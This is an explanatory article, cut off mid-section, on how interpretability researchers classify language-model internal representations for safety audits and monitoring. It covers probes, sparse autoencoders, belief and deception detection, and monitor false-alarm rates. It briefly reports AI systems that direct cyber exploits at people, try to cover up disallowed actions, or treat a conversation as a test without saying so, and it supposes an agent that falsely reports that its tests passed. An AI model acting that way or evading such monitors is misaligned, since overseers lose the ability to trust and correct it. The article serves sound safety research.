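# Classifying the internal representations of AI models for safety analysis

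## What is being classified, and for what purpose

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Researchers typically link a pattern in the model's internal numbers to something a person would recognise, such as sadness, flattery, a security hole in code, or a conversation that looks like a test. Such a pattern is a representation, in the loose sense of an internal state that carries information about something. Stricter senses require that the model can use the information, or does use it. A single model yields millions of candidates, so researchers sort them into classes that people who check models for safety can use instead of working with individual patterns. These people may look up every representation classed under "deception" before a release, or set an alarm for those classed under "signs of being tested". How far they can trust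 the results depends on what the researchers sorted and what rule they used.

### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the list at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its result back to it. Within a layer, the attention part carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to generate the next token.

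An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer while processing one token. Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show what researchers do with them. Suppose a toy model produces the activation (2, −1, 3) on a token in an angry email and (1, 4, 0.5) on a token in a friendly one. Suppose also that researchers have compared many emails of both kinds and found that anger goes with movement along (0.6, 0, 0.8). That is a direction: a line in activation space along which some property appears to vary. This one has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. To see how far the angry activation lies along it, one multiplies entry by entry and adds up:

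$$2 \times 0.6 + (-1) \times 0 + 3 \times 0.8 = 3.6$$

The result is the projection of the activation onto the direction. For the friendly email it is 0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.0. The 4 in the middle is the largest number in either list, but it doesn't affect the result because it is multiplied by 0.

A probe is a simple classifier built on such readings. Here it could be the rule "angry if the projection exceeds 2", though in practice a computer fits the direction and the threshold together from labelled examples. A working probe shows that the information can be read from the model's internal representations, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists this among the method's unsolved problems.

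A neuron is the special case in which the direction lies along a single coordinate axis, such as (0, 1, 0). In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) add that the term is meaningful only where the network's design treats those axes differently from other directions. Feed-forward layers meet this condition because each neuron computes one weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a fixed non-linear function and writes the result back along its own output direction. Neurons were the obvious first thing to classify, but a single neuron may respond both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars, and researchers still dispute whether neurons are good units to classify.

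### Dictionaries of directions

Fitting a probe requires a property chosen in advance and examples labelled for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. The method is based on what Bereska and Gavves call the superposition hypothesis: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets a direction almost at right angles to the others, though the concepts then interfere with each other somewhat. If only a few concepts are present at each token, it should be possible to identify the few directions that make up an activation.

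Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. They took activations **x** from the residual stream halfway through the model and trained a two-step network on them:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

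The first step computes a strength for each entry *i* of a large dictionary (ReLU replaces negative values with zero). The second rebuilds the activation as a sum of the dictionary's directions **d**, each weighted by its strength. Training shrinks the squared difference between **x** and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total strength in use, so that most strengths end up at exactly zero. One entry of the dictionary, with its strength and its direction, is an SAE latent. (Many papers, this one included, call it a "feature".)

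The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Any catalogue of the latents therefore leaves out up to 35% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

### Changing the numbers

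Researchers use two interventions to test whether a direction affects what the model does. In steering, they add a vector to the activation and watch the output. Adding twice the anger direction to the toy activation gives (3.2, −1, 4.6) and raises the projection from 3.6 to 5.6. In ablation, they remove the direction from the activation. Subtracting 3.6 times the anger direction leaves (−0.16, −1, 0.12), whose projection is zero. If the toy model then stops replying to angry emails in a soothing tone, the direction affected the tone.

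A rhyme shows steering at work in a real model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to turn the words back into an activation. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description so that it spoke of a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and took the difference Δ. They then added Δ to the real activation **h**, scaled to a chosen multiple α of that activation's own length:

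$$\mathbf{h} \rightarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When α was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, so the evidence supports an influence on the rhyme but not full control of it.

Ablation can identify influential latents that a ranking by activity would miss. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set the active latents to zero one at a time. The five whose removal most weakened the answer "Sacramento" stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which form a plausible chain of steps. By strength of activity, however, the Lakers latent ranked 70th and the California latent 97th. Just three of the ten most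 active latents were among the ten with the largest effect, so classifying only the most active ones would have missed most of those that produced the answer. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts ablation revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

### Which version of the model

Each of these measurements applies to one version of a model. A developer first trains a base model only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using examples of good answers and rewards for outputs that score well. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint has its own activations, so a direction that tracks flattery in one may track something else, or nothing, in another. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet came from the finished assistant, although Templeton and colleagues note that their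 method also works on the base model.

### From a list of findings to a taxonomy

The first large catalogues covered image models. In 2020, interpretability researchers sorted the first 1,056 neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, into families such as edge, curve and fur detectors. They called the families ad hoc, since they suspected that some were real but used others only as a convenience for talking to one another. For language models, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI designed in 2019, each trained from a different random starting point. Depending on the model, 1–5% of neurons fired on the same inputs in every copy. Many of these fell into a few families, including neurons for a particular word, a letter of the alphabet, the previous token, position in the text, grammar and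 topic. A few months later, Templeton and colleagues listed "safety-relevant features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, including latents for security flaws and backdoors in code, bias, sycophancy, deception, the pursuit of power, and dangerous or criminal content.

A taxonomy, in the sense used here, is a set of named classes with rules for deciding which representation belongs to which. The GPT-2 work comes closer to this than the Claude list does. After inspecting many neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, each based on a yes-or-no label for every token, such as "contains a digit". The score is the share of the variation in a neuron's activity that disappears once one knows the label:

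$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here *v* is the neuron's activity, *y* the label, σ² the variance and β the fraction of tokens for which the label is true. A neuron with activity 5 after every comma and 0 everywhere else scores 1 on the label "the previous token contains a comma", while a neuron whose activity is unrelated to commas scores 0. Anyone can apply this test to a new neuron and get the same answer. Topics and concepts are harder to label, though. The researchers had only rough labels for them, and they say that many interpretable neurons remained uncategorised for this reason.

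The criterion for the Claude list was that a latent be plausibly connected to a way AI systems cause harm. This is a judgement about subject matter, and careful people could disagree about borderline cases. The latents came largely from targeted searches, in which the team gave the model prompts about a topic of concern and looked at which latents became active, often screening out those that were also active on unrelated prompts. This is a sensible way to find examples, but it does not show how many others the search missed.

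A taxonomy also leads us to expect that what is true of one member of a class will be true of the others. Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by their effect on the next token. "Prediction" neurons raise the probability of a small, coherent set of tokens, such as years, and "suppression" neurons lower it. Surprisingly, suppression neurons were far more active when the next token did come from the suppressed set. The researchers think these neurons temper a prediction that is plausible but uncertain. Each class also tended to appear in the same part of the network. In all five copies of the medium-sized GPT-2, prediction neurons became more common from about the halfway point, then gave way to suppression neurons near the end. Larger models from another family showed much the same pattern. A researcher who finds a new suppression neuron can therefore roughly predict where it will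 be in the network and when it will be active.

Safety work routinely relies on this kind of inference, usually with less support. If steering with one "deception" latent makes a model lie, it doesn't follow that every latent under that heading is a sign of lying. Templeton and colleagues warn against this inference because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and a latent that responds to the topic of deception could be related to any of them.

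### Three uses in safety work

Since about 2025, the large interpretability teams have tied their work more closely to practical safety problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from ambitious reverse engineering. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that an easier method, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, may be becoming less effective. Developers can often detect problems this way, but if models write out less of their reasoning, safety analysis would depend more on classifying their internal states. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November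 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Classification errors matter least in audits before release, because auditors have time to check a suspicion by other means. A class that sometimes raises a false alarm is therefore still useful. Gaps are the greater danger, because auditors may not examine a kind of misbehaviour that has no class. Anthropic practised auditing in a blind game. One team trained a model with a known defect and gave it, with a representative part of its training data, to four other teams, who had to work out what was wrong. In the real audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text descriptions of activations to find cases in which the model represented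 a conversation as a test without writing that it was one. The descriptions sometimes contain false statements about the conversation, but this was tolerable in the audit because the team backed up its findings with independent methods.

Monitoring a model in use leaves much less room for error. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the purpose as detecting mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, and triggering an automatic safeguard or a human review. Someone has to fix the class and its threshold in advance, and both must work on conversations nobody anticipated. False alarms also matter far more. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, the model does something seriously wrong in ten of them, and a monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would then have to go through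 about 10,000 false alarms a day to find the ten real cases. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translations of internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The remaining use is investigating something that has already gone wrong. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits that AI systems directed at real people and attempts to cover up disallowed actions, and notes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. For this use, a class has to support a claim about causes, and often it has to mean the same thing in an early checkpoint as in the finished model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a small example. Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. The descriptions of the activations referred to the language well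 before the model wrote any of it, and they pointed to a hypothesis that the user was not a native English speaker. Classifying the episodes as "beliefs about the user" would have been accurate but would not have fixed the fault. The investigators followed this lead to the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language.

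## Deciding what counts as a representation

Before sorting representations into classes, researchers have to decide which internal states count as representations. A loose rule includes almost everything in the network, while a strict one can leave out states that matter later. Researchers often leave this choice unstated, because neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use "representation" for different things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts these uses into three levels. At Level 1, a state only has to carry information about something. At Level 2, the information also has to be useful for the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. At Level 3, the system has to actually use it. The paper doesn't treat higher levels as better, since each level suits a different kind of research.

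A toy case shows why the level matters. Suppose a chat model is supposed to refuse harmful requests. One of its layers computes a number *u*, about +2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones, and adds it to the residual stream along a direction that no later layer reads. Whether the model refuses depends on another number, *v*, which an earlier layer wrote along a different direction. An auditor who knows none of this trains a probe on the output of the layer that computes *u*. The probe correctly labels 97% of new requests as harmful or harmless.

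### Level 1: the state carries information

At Level 1, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, provided the dependence isn't a coincidence. So *u* represents harmfulness, every layer of a network represents the input, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This is the usual sense in machine learning, and it lets researchers compare the mathematical properties of internal states without first deciding what a "real" representation is.

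The auditor may conclude that information separating her harmful requests from her harmless ones is present at this layer. She can also use the probe as an alarm for similar requests. In that case the auditor, not the model, is using the state, much as an engineer could build a login system on someone's brainwaves without caring what the brain does with them (a comparison from Baker and colleagues). The alarm may work well, but the model's performance doesn't depend on *u*, so further training could change what *u* tracks without any visible loss of quality.

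She can't yet say what *u* is about. The harmful requests in her test set may share a vocabulary, or mostly concern weapons, in which case *u* correlates with those properties too. For the same reason, Level 1 provides no way to identify a misrepresentation. Suppose *u* is +2 for a history student's question about poison gas. One could say that the model mistook a harmless request for a harmful one, or that *u* accurately carries information about a broader category, "harmful requests and history questions about weapons". Calling the reading an error requires a claim about what the state is supposed to track, which a correlation doesn't provide.

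### Level 2: the information is useful or usable

Usefulness and usable format are separate conditions. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further before a simple readout could do so. Conversely, a rat in a maze might have the texture of the walls available in a convenient format but have no use for it. Researchers usually test the format with a linear probe because they assume that later layers can read roughly what the probe can. In the toy model, *u* meets both conditions because refusing harmful requests is part of the model's task and a simple threshold is enough to read *u*.

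Once we assign a representation a task, we can count some of its responses as errors. If the task is to pick out harmful requests, then +2 for the history student is a mistake. Baker and colleagues make the same point about people who see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds identically to faces and outlets, Level 1 lets us say only that it represents "faces or outlets". But if its task is to find other people, it misrepresents the outlets. These judgments are only as good as the choice of task. A colleague who thinks the model should flag every question about weapons would count the +2 as correct, and Level 2 gives us no way to settle who is right.

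The auditor can now say that the model could act on the information with little further processing. If the model helps with harmful requests that the probe catches, the cause isn't a lack of readable information, and the developer might be able to train later layers to use *u*. The auditor still doesn't know whether the model currently acts on *u*.

### Level 3: the model uses the state

To test whether *u* contributes to the refusals, the auditor has to intervene by setting *u* to zero (ablation) and running the requests again. In the toy model, every refusal stays the same, so *u* does not represent harmfulness at Level 3, however accurate the probe is. She should not cite *u* to explain a refusal or expect editing it to make the model safer. If the refusals had stopped, she could have said that *u* contributes to them.

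Even a test showing that an internal state is a representation would not settle what the state represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the frog's attempt to catch prey. They still disagree about whether the region's activity represents "frog food" or "small moving objects".

A negative result is also limited, because it covers only the conditions tested. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound, which has little effect on their behaviour until they learn the language. A model could likewise contain a state that does nothing on ordinary requests but affects its behaviour after more training or on an unusual prompt. An audit for hidden problems should therefore not discard a state just because it fails an ablation test. It makes more sense to admit states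 at Level 2 and require Level 3 before using them to explain what the model did.

Researchers sometimes think about representations at one level and publish at another. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally asked visitors to their poster which level they used in their thinking and which they used in their publications. Some used a lower level in their publications, and none used a higher one. Their papers may therefore contain Level 3 ideas in the discussion but only Level 1 or 2 evidence in the results.

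### Harding's criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned conditions that many philosophers accept into tests for language models. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
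- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a given input.

For information, a successful probe is enough. Let *Z* be the label (harmful or harmless), *h* the activation, and *L* the probe's average loss on new examples, measured in bits. Then

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \ \geq\ H(Z) - L$$

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the activation, *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and *I* is the information gained. If half the requests are harmful, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe that is right 97% of the time, and always 97% confident, has a loss of about 0.19 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.81 bits about harmfulness. This is only a lower bound. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, because a better probe might find it.

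The test of use is stricter than the auditor's ablation. The intervention must make every successful probe less certain about the property, if the probe is a plausible stand-in for how later layers read the activations. It must also leave probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

The toy model shows why one probe isn't enough. Its residual stream contains both *u* and *v*, and the model reads information about harmfulness from *v*. Someone could remove *u*, see no change and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that information. Checking other properties guards against the opposite error, which is to conclude that the model uses the information when the output got worse because a crude intervention damaged the grammar.

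Harding also requires the output to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, that is evidence that the model was using the information, but a switch to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1% is not. No experiment can try every probe or check every other property, so she treats the tests as an ideal that real experiments approximate to varying degrees.

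Testing for misrepresentation requires the reverse experiment, in which a researcher corrects the state and checks whether the output improves. Suppose a burglar posing as a novelist asks how to disable an alarm, *v* comes out at −2, and the model helps. If the model refuses once a researcher sets *v* to +2 and changes nothing else, then *v* misrepresented the request. If *v* was already at +2 and the model helped anyway, it had the right information and mishandled it. A developer would want to know which fault occurred, because the first requires better recognition of disguised requests and the second requires a change in how the model responds to requests it has recognised.

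Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves misrepresentation out of the definition. He requires that the state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enable behaviour robust to small changes in conditions, and that the state help cause that behaviour. He argues against the idea that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. A driver who consistently reads an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. Another driver, whose map is wrong about everything except the highways, will do fine on the highways.

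I think these examples establish less than Yetman wants. They show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, but the bad map is itself a misrepresentation, and Harding requires only that error be possible. Yetman's example of knowledge is a better counterexample, because knowledge represents the world and by definition cannot be false, but Harding's criteria concern components of a system, not what a whole person knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the criterion and test it by causing an error. They copy information about a property into the activation for an input that lacks it, and check whether the model becomes more likely to treat the input as having it. This test is easier to run than a correction test, but it is nearly a second test of use. For a taxonomy, the definition matters less than the experiment,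 because a class meant to explain a model's failures needs a correction test even if the taxonomy's builder agrees with Yetman.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" can refer to either the vehicle of a representation or its content. Philosophers use "vehicle" for the thing inside the system that does the representing, and "content" for what the representation is about. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content. In a language model, the vehicle might be a pattern of activations or a direction, and the content might be harmfulness or the Golden Gate Bridge.

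Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, shows that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for parts of a network and for properties of the things it represents. In an influential 2020 paper on image models, Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features, which places features inside the network. They also described neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are properties of the dog.

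This ambiguity can cause errors in a taxonomy. In the toy model, *u* and *v* are different vehicles with roughly the same content. A catalogue organised by content would put both under "harmful request", and a reader might then wrongly expect what holds for *v* to hold for *u*, although only *v* affects refusals. Conversely, Harding points out that one pattern of activations can carry information about several properties at once, such as a noun's number and the structure of the sentence. An entry in a taxonomy should therefore name both the vehicle and the content, and state the evidence that connects them.

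Even an entry like that leaves out the model's attitude to the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that believing the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire. A state about a burning house could be involved in either, or in writing a story.

### Belief as the hard case

Attitudes matter most in the study of deception. Suppose a coding agent reports that all the tests passed when two had failed. It lied if it believed that two had failed, but made a mistake if it had lost track of the results. Williams and colleagues cite standard definitions on which lying means asserting something false that one doesn't believe, and deceiving means intentionally causing someone else to hold a false belief. A weaker definition, which calls a model deceptive whenever its answers predictably mislead people, would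 make deception depend only on outputs and their effects. That would defeat the purpose of looking for deception inside the model.

Beliefs are harder to identify in a language model than in an animal or a person. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This is one reason reliably labelled examples of deception are scarce.

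Theories of belief differ in how much internal structure they require. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have the right dispositions, for example to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a system when doing so predicts its actions well enough. Representationalists also require an internal state with the matching content, such as a sentence in an inner "language of thought".

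The behavioural case has become much stronger. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict what a model would say and do. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case, they used three prompts to ask how likely something was and 13 to ask for a decision, sometimes with stated costs or betting odds.

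Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is 15%. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a needless test, it should recommend testing whenever the probability exceeds 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, so it should say yes. If missing a case is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33% and it should say no. Real models are noisier than this, so Smolin and Wilder fitted a curve for each decision *j*:

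$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here *z* is the degree of belief, *a<sub>j</sub>* = 1 means the model outputs yes, and logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Because *β<sub>j</sub>* must be positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Such restrictions are essential because a single number could otherwise encode almost any behaviour.

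They inferred *z* from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the responses to different cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The predictions also remained accurate for areas and ways of posing the decision not used in the fitting. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the results. Weaker models were less consistent. For instance, they often needed a higher probability before accepting a bet than before making an equivalent decision.

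These results make it hard to argue that belief is a useless concept for capable models, but they give less support to a lie detector. The method infers *z* only from the model's outputs, and the tasks gave the models no reason to mislead anyone (in Werewolf, they judged from the viewpoint of a player who was not the werewolf). A model that answered all 16 prompts consistently with the same falsehood would appear to believe it. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief also requires a particular kind of internal state.

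Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for an internal state that represents belief, although they accept that many theories of belief don't require one. They recommend this for practical reasons. Researchers have complete access to a model's internals, but its behaviour was then limited and nobody could pay it to bet honestly. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Readings of the state should be accurate on questions whose answers the model can be expected to have learned. They should also be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence doesn't change them and negating it reverses them. The same method of reading should work across subjects, and the model should use the state when producing its output.

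Accuracy alone is a weak standard because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth in a typical test set. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had presented as reading a model's beliefs. On common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probes were not reading the model's beliefs about those facts.

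The practical argument for looking inside a model has since weakened somewhat for ordinary judgements. In the most capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested, simply asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The argument still holds for deception, because there the model's answers are in doubt.

A researcher could also combine the two approaches by looking for a direction that tracks *z*, shifting the activations along it, and checking whether all 13 decisions change together. If they did, there would be much stronger grounds for calling the direction a "belief" than if it only separated true sentences from false ones. For lie detection, the most interesting result would be a direction that changed the model's decisions but not the probability it reported.

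## Choosing the unit to classify

After deciding what counts as a representation, researchers still have to choose which pieces of the model's activity to name. Information about harmful requests might appear in the activity of forty neurons, along one direction in the residual stream, in three latents of a dictionary, or in a sentence that another model writes about the activation. Two researchers who study the same model on the same text but choose different units can produce lists with no entries in common. The units also differ greatly in the resources they require, and each makes some of what the model represents hard to see.

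### Directions from labelled examples

The unit that takes the least compute is a direction for a concept that the researcher has named in advance. One simple way to find a direction for harmfulness is to subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Checking a token then takes a single projection onto that direction, so it is practical for a monitor to check every token of every conversation.

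As with any probe, the direction will partly track whatever else distinguishes the two sets of examples, such as rudeness or length. The bigger drawback for an audit is that labelled examples only help an auditor test for something they already suspect.

### Superposition

Neurons can serve as the unit without labels or extra training, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a more convenient case, in which each neuron of an image classifier would fire only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve.

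One explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents its concepts as overlapping directions. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with five concepts in two neurons. If the activities of the two neurons are coordinates on a sheet of paper, the concepts can be drawn as five evenly spaced arrows of length 1: rain at (1, 0), tax at (0.31, 0.95), chess at (−0.81, 0.59), Latin at (−0.81, −0.59) and bread at (0.31, −0.95).

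A text about rain produces the activation (1, 0). Its projection is 1 on rain, 0.31 on tax and bread, and −0.81 on chess and Latin. A later layer that applies a threshold of 0.5 therefore recovers only rain. But someone who looks only at the first neuron sees it fire for rain, tax and bread, which are unrelated.

The scheme fails when certain concepts occur together. A text about a chess game in the rain produces (0.19, 0.59), the sum of the rain and chess arrows. Its projection is only 0.19 on each of those arrows but 0.62 on the tax arrow, so the later layer would treat it as a text about tax. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if most concepts are absent most of the time. Real models also have thousands of dimensions, which can fit far more directions that barely overlap.

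*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition and polysemantic neurons are different things. For example, two neurons might represent just two concepts, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts are not in superposition, yet the first neuron fires for both. A polysemantic neuron is therefore only weak evidence of superposition.

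### How a dictionary separates the concepts

A sparse autoencoder gives each concept its own entry, however many neurons the concept is spread over. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version in matrix form:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$$

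This is essentially the calculation behind Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, done for all latents at once. The vector **z** contains the latents' strengths, and the columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub> are their directions.

A working dictionary for the two-neuron example can be written by hand. Each row of *W*<sub>enc</sub> is twice one of the five arrows, every entry of **b**<sub>enc</sub> is −1, **b**<sub>pre</sub> is zero, and the columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub> are the arrows themselves. For the rain text, the rain latent gets 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. The tax and bread latents get 2 × 0.31 − 1 = −0.38, and chess and Latin get even lower values, so ReLU sets all four to zero. The decoder then returns exactly (1, 0). For the chess game in the rain, however, only the tax latent is active, at about 0.24, which is the same mistake the later layer makes.

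In a real model nobody knows the directions beforehand, so training has to find them by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty on the strengths. One drawback of the penalty is that it shrinks even the strengths of latents that should be active. Gao and colleagues avoid it with an encoder called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero:

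$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The researcher still has to choose *k* and the number of latents, and both choices affect which classes come out.

Training a dictionary for a large model takes a lot of computing power. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. In their experiments, up to 90% of latents stopped activating during training unless they took countermeasures, which kept the share to 7% in the largest dictionary. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from zeroing the whole activation. Percentages for different dictionaries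 are therefore comparable only if they come from the same measure.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee good classes either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time. It would have a separate entry for each activation, so it would not group activations into classes.

### Same data, different latents

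If dictionaries recovered the model's own concepts, two dictionaries trained on the same data should contain the same concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

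Latents have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair each latent in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles). They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 42% of the latents were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger open model, 30% were shared.

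Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Many of these unshared latents were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted the latent's activity. This latent's closest match in the other dictionary was active on short strings of characters inside longer words.

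If a dictionary has no latent for some kind of deception, an auditor can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it, because training with another seed might have produced one. Dictionaries trained from different seeds overlapped less when they were larger and more when they were trained for longer. TopK dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better for a given number of active latents, were less reproducible than those trained with a penalty on the latents' activation strengths. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found overlaps above 90%, but they used smaller dictionaries trained with that penalty.

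Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in an independent run. The stable latents carried most of the signal needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns, but as a group they reflected structure that recurred across runs.

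For example, suppose some property of the text moves the activation within a plane. One run might cover the plane with latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each latent is then 60° from its nearest counterpart in the other run, with a cosine of 0.5, so all six count as unshared even though both runs found the same plane.

A taxonomy could classify groups of latents that span the same space, or keep only latents that recur across several runs. The second option would be risky in a safety audit because the auditor may be looking for a latent that is active only on a rare trigger. Such a latent has little effect on average over ordinary text, so it may not recur across runs.

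### The case for returning to neurons

A neuron is part of the model itself, so it doesn't depend on the random seed of a second training run. In October and November 2026, researchers at two companies argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, working in Anthropic's Fellows programme, changed what they measured. The usual method collects texts that make a neuron fire and looks for a common theme. They looked instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always some multiple of one fixed vector **w**:

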